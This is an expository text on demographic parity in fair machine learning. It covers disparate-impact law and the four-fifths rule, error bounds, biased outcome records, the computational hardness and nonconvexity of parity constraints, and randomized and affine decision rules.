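The dispute is partly about what a disparity shows. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so liability for disparities pressures employers to balance their workforces by race. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends disparate-impact doctrine as a check on whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows thinks this check is especially important for AI hiring tools, which can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

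### Comparing the law with the formula

The four-fifths ratio and the difference in rates that researchers usually report can disagree sharply:

| Acceptance rates | Difference | Ratio of acceptance rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 85% | 15 points | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The first two pairs have the same difference, but only the second passes the guideline. The third pair also passes, although its difference is well above the 10 points that researchers often treat as acceptable. The last column gives the smaller rejection rate divided by the larger, and shows that the ratio, unlike the difference, depends on which outcome one counts. Acceptance rates of 90% and 95% look nearly equal, but members of the first group are twice as likely to be rejected.

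Some technical papers do use the ratio. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, express the avoidance of disparate impact as a pair of inequalities. If a₁ and a₂ are the two acceptance rates, the inequalities are

δa₁ ≤ a₂ and δa₂ ≤ a₁,

with δ = 0.8 for the four-fifths rule. Setting δ = 1 gives exact acceptance-rate parity. The inequalities capture the tolerance in the guideline, but not the employer's defense or the search for an alternative.

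To see how much those steps matter, suppose an employer used the entrance test from the running example to hire people. A cut-off of 47 accepts 90.3% of group 1 and 72.6% of group 2. The ratio is 0.80, which just passes the guideline, but any higher whole-number cut-off fails. At 65 the ratio is 0.004. However, the score equals expected performance in both groups. If the job really required performance at that level, the employer would have a strong defense even at 65, and the plaintiff would need to find another selection method that worked equally well. Demographic parity has no such defense, so the rule violates it whether the test measures job performance or something irrelevant.

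The law is also narrower than the formula in some respects. Title VII applies to employment, and a plaintiff challenges a particular practice. The four-fifths guideline compares selection rates, so it does not directly limit differences in scores among the people an employer selects.

### Disparate impact and predicting the group

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015) connected the four-fifths rule to how well one can guess a person's group from the other features. Their theorem applies to two groups and yes/no decisions. They define disparate impact against group 2 as b/a ≤ 0.8, where a is the acceptance rate in group 1 and b > 0 is the rate in group 2.

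They measure a guess g(X) of a person's group by its balanced error rate, the plain average of its error rates in the two groups:

BER(g) = ½ [P(g(X) = 2 | S = 1) + P(g(X) = 1 | S = 2)].

Random guessing gives 1/2 and perfect guessing gives 0. The theorem states that a decision rule based on X with disparate impact exists exactly when some function g guesses the group with

BER(g) ≤ 1/2 − b/8.

Here b is the share of group 2 that the decision rule accepts or, equivalently, the share that g wrongly places in group 1.

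The proof turns a decision into a guess. Read "accept" as "group 1" and "reject" as "group 2". This guess is wrong for a share 1 − a of group 1 and a share b of group 2, so

BER = ½ (1 − a + b) = 1/2 − (a − b)/2.

Disparate impact means that a ≥ 1.25b, or equivalently a − b ≥ b/4. Substituting this into the formula gives BER ≤ 1/2 − b/8. The steps are reversible, so if a guess meets the bound, accepting the people it places in group 1 gives a decision rule with disparate impact.

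The theorem is about whether the features make disparate impact possible, not whether a particular rule has it. If nobody can guess the group from X better than at random, every group-blind rule satisfies parity. If some method of guessing the group from X has a balanced error rate of 0.4 or less, there is a group-blind rule with disparate impact. In the running example, the best method of guessing from the test score has a balanced error rate of about 0.23.

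But the threshold depends on b, which is a property of the rule rather than of the data. A rule that accepts 2% of group 1 and 1% of group 2 has an acceptance ratio of 0.5. If we use its decisions to guess a person's group, the balanced error rate is 0.495, almost as bad as tossing a coin. So features that seem to reveal very little about group membership can still allow a large disparity when a rule accepts few people.

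### The conflict with disparate treatment

Title VII also prohibits disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) explain that disparate treatment includes decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic and intentional discrimination through a proxy, such as a literacy test for voters.

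The simplest way to equalize acceptance rates is to give each group its own cut-off. To accept the top tenth of each group in the running example, the college would set a cut-off of 72.8 for group 1 and 56.4 for group 2. It would then reject a member of group 1 who scored 70 and accept a member of group 2 who scored 60. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited American employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

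The Supreme Court considered a less direct use of race in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the case as proof that disparate-impact law drives employers to discriminate by race, but the ruling also shows that fear of liability alone does not excuse such a decision.

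Some machine-learning methods try to satisfy both requirements by using S in training to equalize acceptance rates but keeping the finished rule group-blind. Lipton and colleagues see a similarity to *Ricci*, in that the designer considers disparities when constructing the test and does not change the results afterward. Still, they doubt that leaving S out of the finished rule settles the legal question.

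Lipton and colleagues first consider the case where the other features reveal the group exactly, so that s = g(x) for some function g. Any group-aware rule f(x, s) can then be rewritten as the group-blind rule f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decision about every person. If the original rule was disparate treatment, they see no reason to regard the rewritten one as less suspect. When the features reveal the group only partly, the finished rule has to rely on features correlated with S, and their experiments suggest that this can harm some members of the group it should help.

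For this reason, Lipton and colleagues call group-blindness "treatment parity" and equal acceptance rates "impact parity". Earlier machine learning papers had used "disparate treatment" for a rule that takes S as an input and "disparate impact" for unequal rates of positive decisions across groups.

The new names make it easier to state where the law and the mathematics differ. A rule with treatment parity can still be disparate treatment if its designer chose the inputs as proxies for race. A rule without impact parity can be lawful if it is job-related and no equally effective alternative has less impact. The names also allow for disagreement about affirmative measures, since Lipton and colleagues point out that disparate treatment is illegal by definition, while the legality of using S as an input is debated.

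### A perfect predictor can violate parity

The main objection to demographic parity is that its definition does not include the true outcome Y. But Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that parity can be checked without reliable records of outcomes, and they say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. A bank, for instance, can compare approval rates today but may have to wait ten years to learn who repaid a mortgage.

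A drawback of demographic parity is that it can rule out a predictor that makes no mistakes. Suppose Y = 1 for applicants who would repay a loan, and let the base rate be the share of a group with Y = 1. If the base rates are 0.5 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, a bank with perfect foresight would approve those shares of each group. Every decision would be correct, but the approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points and their ratio would be 0.6.

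Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a lower bound on the errors that parity requires. Let r₁ and r₂ be the base rates, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of each group for which a yes/no rule is wrong. In either group, the acceptance rate can differ from the base rate only if the rule makes errors, so the difference between them is at most the error rate. Under parity both groups have the same acceptance rate a, which gives

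|r₁ − r₂| ≤ |r₁ − a| + |a − r₂| ≤ e₁ + e₂.

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.2, no matter how good the data or the algorithm. A bank with perfect information can reach this minimum. If it approves 40% of each group, it turns down 10% of group 1, all of whom would have repaid, and gives 10% of group 2 loans they will not repay. If it approves 50% of each group, it makes no errors in group 1 but gives 20% of group 2 loans they will not repay.

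The bound does not determine how the errors are split between the groups. If group 2 is 10% of applicants, the most accurate choice is to approve 50% of both groups, which puts all the errors in group 2. The overall error rate is then 0.02, but the error rate in group 2 is 0.2.

Allowing the acceptance rates to differ by d lowers the bound on the sum of the error rates to |r₁ − r₂| − d, by the same argument. The bank could meet the four-fifths guideline by approving 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, with error rates that add up to 0.1. Under the three-step legal test, it might not have to make any errors, because a perfect predictor of the outcome that matters would be easy to justify and no alternative with a smaller disparity could be equally accurate.

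Parity also conflicts with equalized odds, a fairness criterion that does use Y. It requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (the share accepted among people with Y = 1) and the same false positive rate (the share accepted among people with Y = 0). If these rates are T and F, the acceptance rate in group s is

Trₛ + F(1 − rₛ) = F + (T − F)rₛ.

Suppose a lender's rule satisfies equalized odds, so that in both groups it accepts a share T of the people who would repay and a share F of those who would not. The overall acceptance rate is the same in both groups only if the base rates of repayment are equal or T = F. If T = F, people who would repay are no more likely to be accepted than people who would not. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious bank whose older and younger applicants have base rates of 0.33 and 0.10. In both age groups, the bank preselects 30%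 of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies both parity and equalized odds, but it is no better than choosing applicants at random.

Demographic parity allows a rule to select people at random in just one group. Suppose 40% of each group would repay a loan, and a bank approves everyone who would repay in group 1, and no one else, but a random 40% of group 2. The approval rates match, yet the bank is always right about group 1 and wrong about 48% of group 2. This could happen without bad intent if the bank had much better data about group 1.

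### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The error bound treats Y as the truth, but in practice Y is often somebody's record or judgment. Suppose that half of each group is qualified for a job. Managers record this correctly for group 1, but they mark 40% of the qualified people in group 2 as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 0.5 and 0.3, as in the loan example. A rule that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes. Judged against the records, however, it is wrong about a fifth of group 2, so its measured error rates for the two groups add up to 0.2, the minimum the bound allows for a rule that satisfies parity. A rule that predicted the records perfectly would have no measured errors, but it would wrongly reject a fifth of group 2.

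Friedler and colleagues, whose work Hertweck and colleagues discuss, defended parity in such cases. Their argument assumes that the groups are equally able and that the measurements distort their abilities. If equally able groups are measured accurately, parity has nothing to correct. If the measurements are biased but the groups also differ in ability, equal acceptance rates may correct too much or too little.

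A parity constraint can even help a learning algorithm recover the correct rule from biased records. In a more extreme version of the example, the features show exactly who is qualified, but managers mark 60% of the qualified people in group 2 as unqualified. A qualified member of group 2 then has only a 40% chance of a positive record, so the group-aware rule that best fits the records accepts the qualified half of group 1 and nobody in group 2.

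Under a parity constraint, the algorithm has to accept the same share of both groups. With equally large groups, the possibilities compare as follows.

| Rule | Error against the records | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit without parity: half of group 1, nobody in group 2 | 10% | 25% |
| Parity: nobody in either group | 35% | 50% |
| Parity: the qualified half of each group | 15% | 0% |
| Parity: everybody | 65% | 50% |

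Among the rules that satisfy parity, the one that best fits the records accepts the qualified half of each group. It predicts the true outcome perfectly, but appears less accurate than the unconstrained rule when tested on the same biased records.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, study this effect in general. They extend a result by Blum and Stangl about data in which members of a disadvantaged group are missing at rates that depend on their outcomes, and some of their positive outcomes are recorded as negative. Blum and Stangl showed that equal opportunity, a constraint that requires equal true positive rates, can recover the most accurate rule even from very biased data, but they gave an example in which demographic parity fails to do so. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which demographic parity does recover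 that rule. These conditions depend on the size of the disadvantaged group, the noise in the original outcomes, and the kind and amount of bias.

Demographic parity can be less reliable than equal opportunity when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but qualified members of group 2 are only half as likely as everyone else to appear in the data. Then only one-third of group 2 is qualified in the data. A rule that accepts exactly the qualified people accepts 50% of group 1 and 33% of group 2, so an algorithm that enforces parity on these data will reject it. The rule still satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts every qualified person in both groups.

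These recovery results also assume that the best rule on unbiased data is fair by the chosen criterion. In the table, parity works because the two groups really are equally qualified. If the managers' records were accurate, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the rule that looks perfect in the table would have a true error of 15%, and the unconstrained algorithm could do better. The records would be identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as an independent assessment of the same people, could show whether the records are accurate.

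### When the difference is real but unjust

Even accurate records can reflect injustice. Hertweck and colleagues separate three stages: the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a decision maker sees. "Life's bias" arises between the first two stages, when schools, family income or stereotypes lead people with the same potential to develop different abilities, and "measurement bias" arises between the last two.

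An example about credit from the philosopher Reuben Binns illustrates the distinction between measurement bias and life's bias. Suppose women have worse repayment records than men. If lenders have allowed men more delays, the records exaggerate the difference, which is measurement bias. If women find repayment harder because they are more often single parents, the records may be accurate, and the difference comes from life's bias. In both cases individual women are disadvantaged by circumstances they didn't choose, so the moral reason for correcting measurement bias seems to apply to life's bias too.

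But not every difference that arises in life is unjust. Some reflect choices for which people are responsible, and theories of justice disagree about whether others are unjust, such as the advantage children get from parents who read them bedtime stories. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a more careful principle, which calls for parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. They reject it with two counterexamples.

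The first case is a serious disorder that develops before birth. Every group has the same innate risk, but discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its children develop the disorder. A therapy given during pregnancy prevents it but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs the therapy. The groups have equal potential and the difference in illness is plainly unjust, yet nobody has reason to prefer equal treatment rates, because they would require either withholding the therapy from someone who needs it or giving it to someone it can only harm.

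This example is convincing for medical treatment, but only because healthy people don't want the therapy. Most applicants who are turned down for a job or a loan did want it. Hertweck and colleagues answer that such goods are not always beneficial either, since a student can suffer from being admitted to a university that is too demanding. A borrower can also suffer from getting a loan and defaulting on it. The strength of their answer depends on how bad failure is for the person compared with never getting the chance.

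In the second counterexample, drones rescue people after a flood. A system that maximizes the number of lives saved sends most drones to the crowded city, where mainly one group lives, and few to the suburbs, where the other lives. A person in the city group is ten times as likely to be rescued as a person in the suburban group. No injustice caused the groups to live apart, and no measurement is biased, but it seems unfair that a person's chance of survival should depend so heavily on group. Hertweck and colleagues think parity has moral weight here, though they would balance it against the number of lives saved. They admit this example is less robust than the first.

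They conclude that the causes of a group difference cannot settle whether to require parity, and suggest also considering how the decisions distribute benefits and harms. In the bank example, where the groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this depends on what happens to the extra people in group 2 who receive loans under parity. If those who default lose their homes, equal approval rates may deepen the disadvantage that caused the difference. The case for parity is stronger if the bank can absorb the losses and a loan helps even some of the defaulters get started in business.

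## Why the constraint is hard to handle mathematically

Chzhen and Schreuder call the demographic parity constraint "not particularly nice to handle" and remark that the functions satisfying it are hard to describe. Most of the difficulty already appears with yes/no decisions and a feature that takes only four values.

### No single prediction can violate it

Demographic parity restricts only the distribution of outputs in each group, so no single output can show whether a prediction rule complies. Many other constraints apply to each prediction separately. If predicted salaries must not be negative, for example, one negative prediction proves a violation. Parity also prevents a designer from correcting predictions one at a time. A designer who raises some people's scores in group 1 must change other scores too, so that the two groups' distributions stay equal.

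Compliance also depends on the population. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model's disparity can be determined only for particular data. On the entrance test, for example, a cut-off of 40 accepts 97.7% of each group. If the mean score in group 2 falls from 50 to 48 the following year, the same cut-off accepts only 94.5% of that group. A change in the relative sizes of the groups would have no effect, because parity compares distributions within groups.

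Compliance on one data set may therefore mean very little. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that accepts all the successful people in a firm's old records and no one else in them, but accepts every applicant in the new data. Such a rule exists if no two people have the same features. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, yet no firm could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should ask how an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants, and should be more suspicious of a complicated model than of a simple one.

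### Parity can depend on exact coincidences

Suppose the only feature is a score from 1 to 4, with these probabilities:

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A deterministic group-blind rule always gives the same output for the same score. For a yes/no rule, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is found by taking the difference between the shares of each group with a given score, then adding these differences over the accepted scores. With four scores, there are sixteen such rules, and the gap is zero for only four of them. One accepts everybody, one accepts nobody, one accepts only scores 1 and 4, and one accepts only scores 2 and 3. The last two each accept half of each group.

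The same reasoning covers rules with more than two outputs. Each output must go to the same share of both groups, so the differences for the scores that receive it must add up to zero. A rule f therefore satisfies parity exactly when f(1) = f(4) and f(2) = f(3). If a high score indicates ability, these rules are of little use because they treat the best and worst applicants alike.

Even these rules exist only because the two distributions mirror each other. If 5% of group 2 moves from score 1 to score 2, the probabilities in group 2 become 0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, and the differences become −0.25, −0.15, 0.1 and 0.3. These differences add up to zero only if all or none of them are selected, so only constant rules satisfy parity.

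For any finite set of feature values, let d(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₂(x). A deterministic group-blind rule f satisfies parity exactly when

Σ d(x) = 0, summing over all x with f(x) = z,

for every output z. Chzhen and Schreuder's general test for group-blind rules extends this idea to features of any kind.

In samples, parity can also depend on coincidences in the group sizes. Suppose a firm has data on 1,000 men and 1,001 women, all with different features. A rule that accepts k men and l women has equal acceptance rates only if k/1000 = l/1001. Since 1,000 and 1,001 have no common divisor greater than 1, a rule that satisfies parity must accept everybody or nobody. Removing one woman from the data makes the groups equal in size, so any rule that accepts as many men as women satisfies parity. There are roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ such rules.

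De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints and its consequences*. If the sizes of two samples have no common divisor greater than 1 and no two individuals have the same features, only constant functions give the samples the same output distribution. Letting the rule use the group label doesn't help, because the label only makes the inputs of the two groups more distinct.

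### Finding a compliant rule is a subset-sum problem

Deciding whether any non-constant deterministic rule satisfies parity can be computationally hard. Such a rule exists exactly when the differences d(x) add up to zero over some, but not all, of the feature values. The rule can then accept people with those values and reject everyone else.

This is a form of subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to zero. Subset sum is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding up its numbers, but no known method finds one quickly for every list. A method that did could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

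The parity question is equally hard because any subset-sum problem can be turned into it. The construction starts with a list of non-zero whole numbers and adds one more, minus their sum, so that the extended list adds up to zero. (If the original numbers already add up to zero, the subset-sum problem is already solved.) Let T be the sum of the positive numbers in the extended list. Each number a in that list gets its own feature value. If a is positive, the feature value has probability a/T in group 1 and zero in group 2. If a is negative, it has probability |a|/T in group 2 and zero in group 1. The probabilities in each group add up to one, and for each feature value, the probability in group 1 minus the probability in group 2 is a/T.

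If some of the original numbers add up to zero, accepting the corresponding feature values gives a non-constant rule that satisfies parity. Conversely, suppose a non-constant yes/no rule satisfies parity. The numbers for the values it accepts add up to zero, and so do the numbers for those it rejects. Only one of these sets contains the extra number, so the other consists of original numbers that add up to zero. The argument also covers rules with more than two outputs, because accepting only the people who receive one particular output turns such a rule into a yes/no rule that still satisfies parity.

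Several related problems are hard for the same reason. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) uses subset sum to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a non-trivial risk score can meet a different set of fairness conditions without splitting up people with the same features. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) also uses subset sum, to show that it is hard to choose a group of people under fairness limits when their protected attributes are uncertain. Laufer and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a firm's classifier has an equally useful alternative with less disparity, even if the firm knows the whole population distribution.

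This hardness matters less in practice, because the problem is hard only when there are many feature values and their probabilities are very finely graded. If every difference is a multiple of 1/1000, a computer can go through the feature values one at a time and keep a list of the gaps it can reach, which never has more than 2,001 entries.

A small tolerance also makes compliance much easier. In the changed four-score example, accepting people with scores 1 and 4 gives acceptance rates of 50% and 45%. With 1,000 men and 1,001 women, accepting 500 of each gives a gap of only 0.05 percentage points.

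Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) give a similar example in *Fairness-aware Classification*, where 51% of male and 48% of female applicants have a high grade average. Acceptance rates are exactly equal only if the rule accepts everyone or no one, but every rule based on this feature keeps the difference within a tolerance of five points. Laufer and colleagues also show that, although finding the least discriminatory classifier may be infeasible, an efficient method can get as close to it as one likes. They conclude that firms can't use computational hardness as an excuse for not looking.

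### Two compliant rules can combine into one that is not

Suppose two examiners assess every applicant. Let U be 1 if the first examiner approves the applicant and 0 otherwise, and define V the same way for the second examiner. Over the whole population, U and V behave like independent fair coin flips. Group 1 is the people the examiners agree on, and group 2 is the people they disagree on, so S is the "exclusive or" of U and V. Each examiner approves half of each group.

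| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U alone | 0 or 1, half each | 0 or 1, half each |
| V alone | 0 or 1, half each | 0 or 1, half each |
| Average of U and V | 0 or 1, half each | always 1/2 |
| Accept if both approve | 50% accepted | 0% accepted |
| Accept if either approves | 50% accepted | 100% accepted |

Parity for U and for V does not restrict how the two vary together within a group, and every combination in the table depends on how they do. The average still satisfies mean parity, as does any average of two rules with equal group means. Requiring both approvals produces the largest disparity possible given that each examiner approves half of each group.

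Real groups would not differ so neatly, but the same problem can arise when two decisions are more strongly correlated in one group than in the other. It can also arise when one rule is applied twice, as in an example from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018). Everyone in one group has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of acceptance. In the other group, half have low qualifications and a 50% chance, and half have high qualifications and are certain to be accepted. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 75%. If everyone applies twice and each person's two decisions are independent, 93.75% of the first group receive at least one acceptance, but only 87.5% of the second.

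Dwork and Ilvento do not regard this as a serious injustice. The second application brings everyone's chances closer together, since people with low qualifications now have a 75% chance and those with medium qualifications have 93.75%. The rule could restore parity by ignoring differences in qualifications within the second group, but Dwork and Ilvento object that this would discard useful information for the sake of a technicality. Still, the example shows that an audit of one stage can miss a disparity in the outcome of a longer process. College applicants care whether they get at least one place, and often whether they also get enough financial aid to accept it. Parity at each college and in each aid office does not guarantee parity in either outcome.

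Applying a function to the output of a compliant rule preserves demographic parity, so parity in a score carries over to any decision based only on that score.

The other safe operation is to choose between compliant rules at random. Suppose the rules f and g have output distributions ν and ρ, each the same in both groups. If we pick f with probability λ and g otherwise, independently of everything about the applicant, the output distribution in both groups is λν + (1 − λ)ρ. In the two-examiner example, flipping a coin to decide whose opinion counts accepts half of each group. This differs from averaging the two opinions, which outputs 1/2 for every applicant the examiners disagree on.

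### Why averaging matters for optimization

A set of rules is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Minimizing a convex quantity, such as squared error, is much easier over a convex set, because any rule that no small change can improve is then the best in the whole set. Without convexity, a search can get stuck at a rule that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

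De Lara and colleagues prove that the set of functions satisfying parity is not convex whenever the groups' feature distributions differ and have densities. Their proof in effect recreates the two-examiner example in the region where the distributions differ. They construct two functions that each satisfy parity, but that agree throughout one group's part of this region and disagree throughout the other's.

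The obvious remedy would be to drop the constraint and add a convex penalty that is zero exactly when parity holds. De Lara and colleagues say that they began their work after failing to find one, and they show in a few lines why they failed. Suppose L is a convex penalty that is never negative, and L(f) = L(g) = 0. Convexity then gives

0 ≤ L(½f + ½g) ≤ ½L(f) + ½L(g) = 0,

so the average of f and g also has zero penalty, even if it violates parity. Any convex penalty that accepts every compliant rule must therefore accept some rules that are not compliant. The squared difference between group averages is one such penalty. It is convex and easy to minimize, but it is zero for the average of the two examiners' opinions.

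Exact acceptance rates for yes/no rules are also awkward to use in training because the step function that turns a score into a decision is neither convex nor differentiable, as *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Developers often replace these rates with convex surrogates, but Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the surrogate gap is zero while the groups' actual acceptance rates differ by 25 percentage points.

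### Randomised decisions make the constraint linear

Many of these problems disappear for yes/no decisions if the rule may use a lottery. Let a(x) be the probability of accepting someone with features x. The acceptance rate in group s is the sum of μₛ(x)a(x) over all x, so parity becomes a single linear equation,

Σ d(x)a(x) = 0.

In the changed four-score example, this is

−0.25a(1) − 0.15a(2) + 0.1a(3) + 0.3a(4) = 0.

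The only deterministic rules that satisfied parity were the constant ones, but the randomized rule with acceptance probabilities (0.6, 1, 0, 1) also satisfies it. It accepts 0.06 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 66% of group 1 and 0.21 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 66% of group 2.

With three or more feature values, the equation always has solutions in which the probabilities are not all equal. With only two values, as in Zhang and colleagues' admissions example, even a lottery can satisfy the equation with unequal probabilities only if the groups have the same distribution. Otherwise, the differences are c and −c for some non-zero c, and the equation forces a(1) = a(2).

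The average of two solutions is also a solution, so the set of compliant acceptance probabilities is convex. The constraint and the expected number of errors are both linear in these probabilities, so finding the most accurate rule is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with many thousands of feature values. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the difference between deterministic and randomised rules by plotting each rule's usefulness against its disparity. Deterministic rules form a grid of separate points, and moving from one point to the next changes the decision about one person. Randomised rules fill the polygon around the grid.

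The constraint is also a linear equation when features are continuous. Divol and Gaucher use such an equation for group-blind rules in their proof about the best classifier, and Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) build a general theory on this linearity in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. They show that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted disparity, so reducing the disparity from two points to one lowers the best achievable accuracy at least as much as reducing it from three to two.

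A lottery can also improve accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows this with an example in which the rule may use the group label. The two groups are equally large. Everyone in group 1 has the same recorded features, and three-quarters of them are qualified. Group 2 has two equally common types, one in which half are qualified and one in which nobody is.

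A deterministic rule must accept all of group 1 or none of it, so under parity it must do the same in group 2. Either way, it misjudges half of all applicants. A rule that accepts a random half of group 1 and all of the more promising type in group 2 accepts 50% of each group and lowers the error rate to 37.5%. Without a parity constraint, randomizing could not improve accuracy, because the best decision for each type of applicant is the one that is more often right.

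The linear equation makes the acceptance rates equal across groups, but not the distributions of the acceptance probabilities. With probabilities of (0.6, 1, 0, 1), 60% of group 1 are certain to be accepted, compared with 45% of group 2. The decisions satisfy parity, but if the college published the probabilities as scores, the scores would satisfy only mean parity.

### The objection to lotteries

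Under the rule just described, two applicants with a score of 1 can submit identical applications and get different answers. Agarwal and Deshpande mention this as a practical limitation, especially when the same person can get a different decision the second time.

Repeated applications can also break parity, as in Dwork and Ilvento's example. If everyone may apply twice and the college draws lots again each time, people with a score of 1 have an 84% chance of being accepted at least once. The overall acceptance rates are then 68.4% in group 1 and 74.4% in group 2.

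A college could avoid this by replacing the lottery with something fixed and irrelevant, such as the last digit of an application number. If the digits are evenly distributed and independent of both score and group, the college can accept applicants with a score of 1 whose number ends in 0 to 5. A person who keeps the same number then always gets the same answer, and the rates are still 66% in both groups. But the decision is just as arbitrary, and an applicant might find it harder to accept than an open lottery.

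Whether a lottery treats identical people differently depends on what counts as treatment. Dwork and Ilvento use a definition of individual fairness that requires people who are similar for the task to have similar probabilities of each outcome. By this definition, the lottery treats everyone with a score of 1 alike, because they all have a 60% chance of acceptance. The rule would probably still violate the definition, because it accepts everyone with a score of 2 and no one with a score of 3.

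The objection is also weaker when few people are subject to the lottery. Parity for two groups is a single equation, so at least one of the most accurate group-blind rules that satisfy it uses a lottery for at most one feature value. If every feature value is rare, that lottery affects few people. In the four-score example, however, the lottery decides the outcome for 10% of group 1 but 35% of group 2.

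### A restricted class may contain only constants

In practice, people who build prediction rules choose a class of functions first and then look for a good one within it. A common choice is the class of affine functions,

f(x) = ⟨β, x⟩ + b,

which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and add a constant b. Chzhen and Schreuder show that parity can eliminate every useful member of this class.

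Suppose the features are normally distributed, with distribution N(m₁, I) in group 1 and N(m₂, 2I) in group 2. Here m₁ and m₂ are the vectors of group means and I is the identity matrix, so the features are independent within each group and have variance 1 in group 1 and variance 2 in group 2. An affine function of normal features is itself normal, so the output distributions are

N(⟨β, m₁⟩ + b, ‖β‖²) in group 1 and N(⟨β, m₂⟩ + b, 2‖β‖²) in group 2,

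where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Parity requires equal variances, so ‖β‖² = 2‖β‖². This is possible only if β = 0, and then f gives everybody the output b.

The proof uses only the variances, so the result holds even if the groups have the same means. It would also hold if the variance in group 2 were 2.01 or 1.01 instead of 2. If that variance were exactly 1, however, any weights with ⟨β, m₁⟩ = ⟨β, m₂⟩ would satisfy parity, and with two or more features some of these rules are not constant. Mean parity requires only that ⟨β, m₁⟩ = ⟨β, m₂⟩, whatever the variances.

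The entrance test example has one feature. The predictions of an affine rule with slope a have a standard deviation of 10|a| in group 1 and 5|a| in group 2, so parity requires a = 0. The most accurate constant rule predicts the average score of 55 for everyone. This adds 87.5 to the squared error, compared with 31.25 for the most accurate group-aware rule that satisfies parity.

Whether allowing a small violation helps depends on how it is measured. The Wasserstein distance W₂ between the groups' outputs is 11.18|a|, where a is the slope, so a tolerance of one point allows a slope of up to 0.089. Applicants with test scores of 40 and 80 would then get predictions less than four points apart. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.541 for every slope except zero, because stretching or shrinking all the outputs does not change the largest gap in acceptance rates. Any tolerance below 0.541 therefore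 still allows only constant predictions.

The average of two affine rules that satisfy parity can also violate it. Suppose two independent normal features have mean zero in both groups, with variances 1 and 2 in group 1 and variances 2 and 1 in group 2. The rules x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both satisfy parity, because each has variance 3 in both groups. Their average is x₁, which violates parity because it has variance 1 in group 1 and variance 2 in group 2. De Lara and colleagues use a different example to prove that the set of rules satisfying parity may not be convex even when the rules are restricted to linear functions.

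A common type of guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough data, a method will find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in a fixed class of functions. If parity leaves only constants in the class, as in the normal example, the best rule predicts the average outcome for everyone, and the method is not guaranteed to do any better. This can happen even when the unconstrained best predictor η is affine, which would seem to make the affine functions an ideal class to choose.

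Useful group-blind rules may still exist. On the entrance test, accepting everyone who scores at least 40 satisfies parity and is not constant, although no non-constant affine score satisfies parity. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore recommend first studying a fairness constraint without restricting the class of predictors.

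## Rules that may use the group label

When a rule may use the group label, its designer can write a separate function for each group. Parity then requires only that these functions have the same output distribution, which removes most of the obstacles to designing group-blind rules. In the entrance test example, a group-blind affine score satisfies parity only if it is constant, but an affine score with a separate slope and intercept for each group can satisfy parity and still be useful.

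### Every compliant rule

Constructing a group-aware rule that satisfies parity means choosing a target distribution ν for the outputs and, for each group s, a function f(·, s) that maps the group's feature distribution μₛ to ν, so that f(·, s)♯μₛ = ν. The functions for different groups need not share anything except this target.

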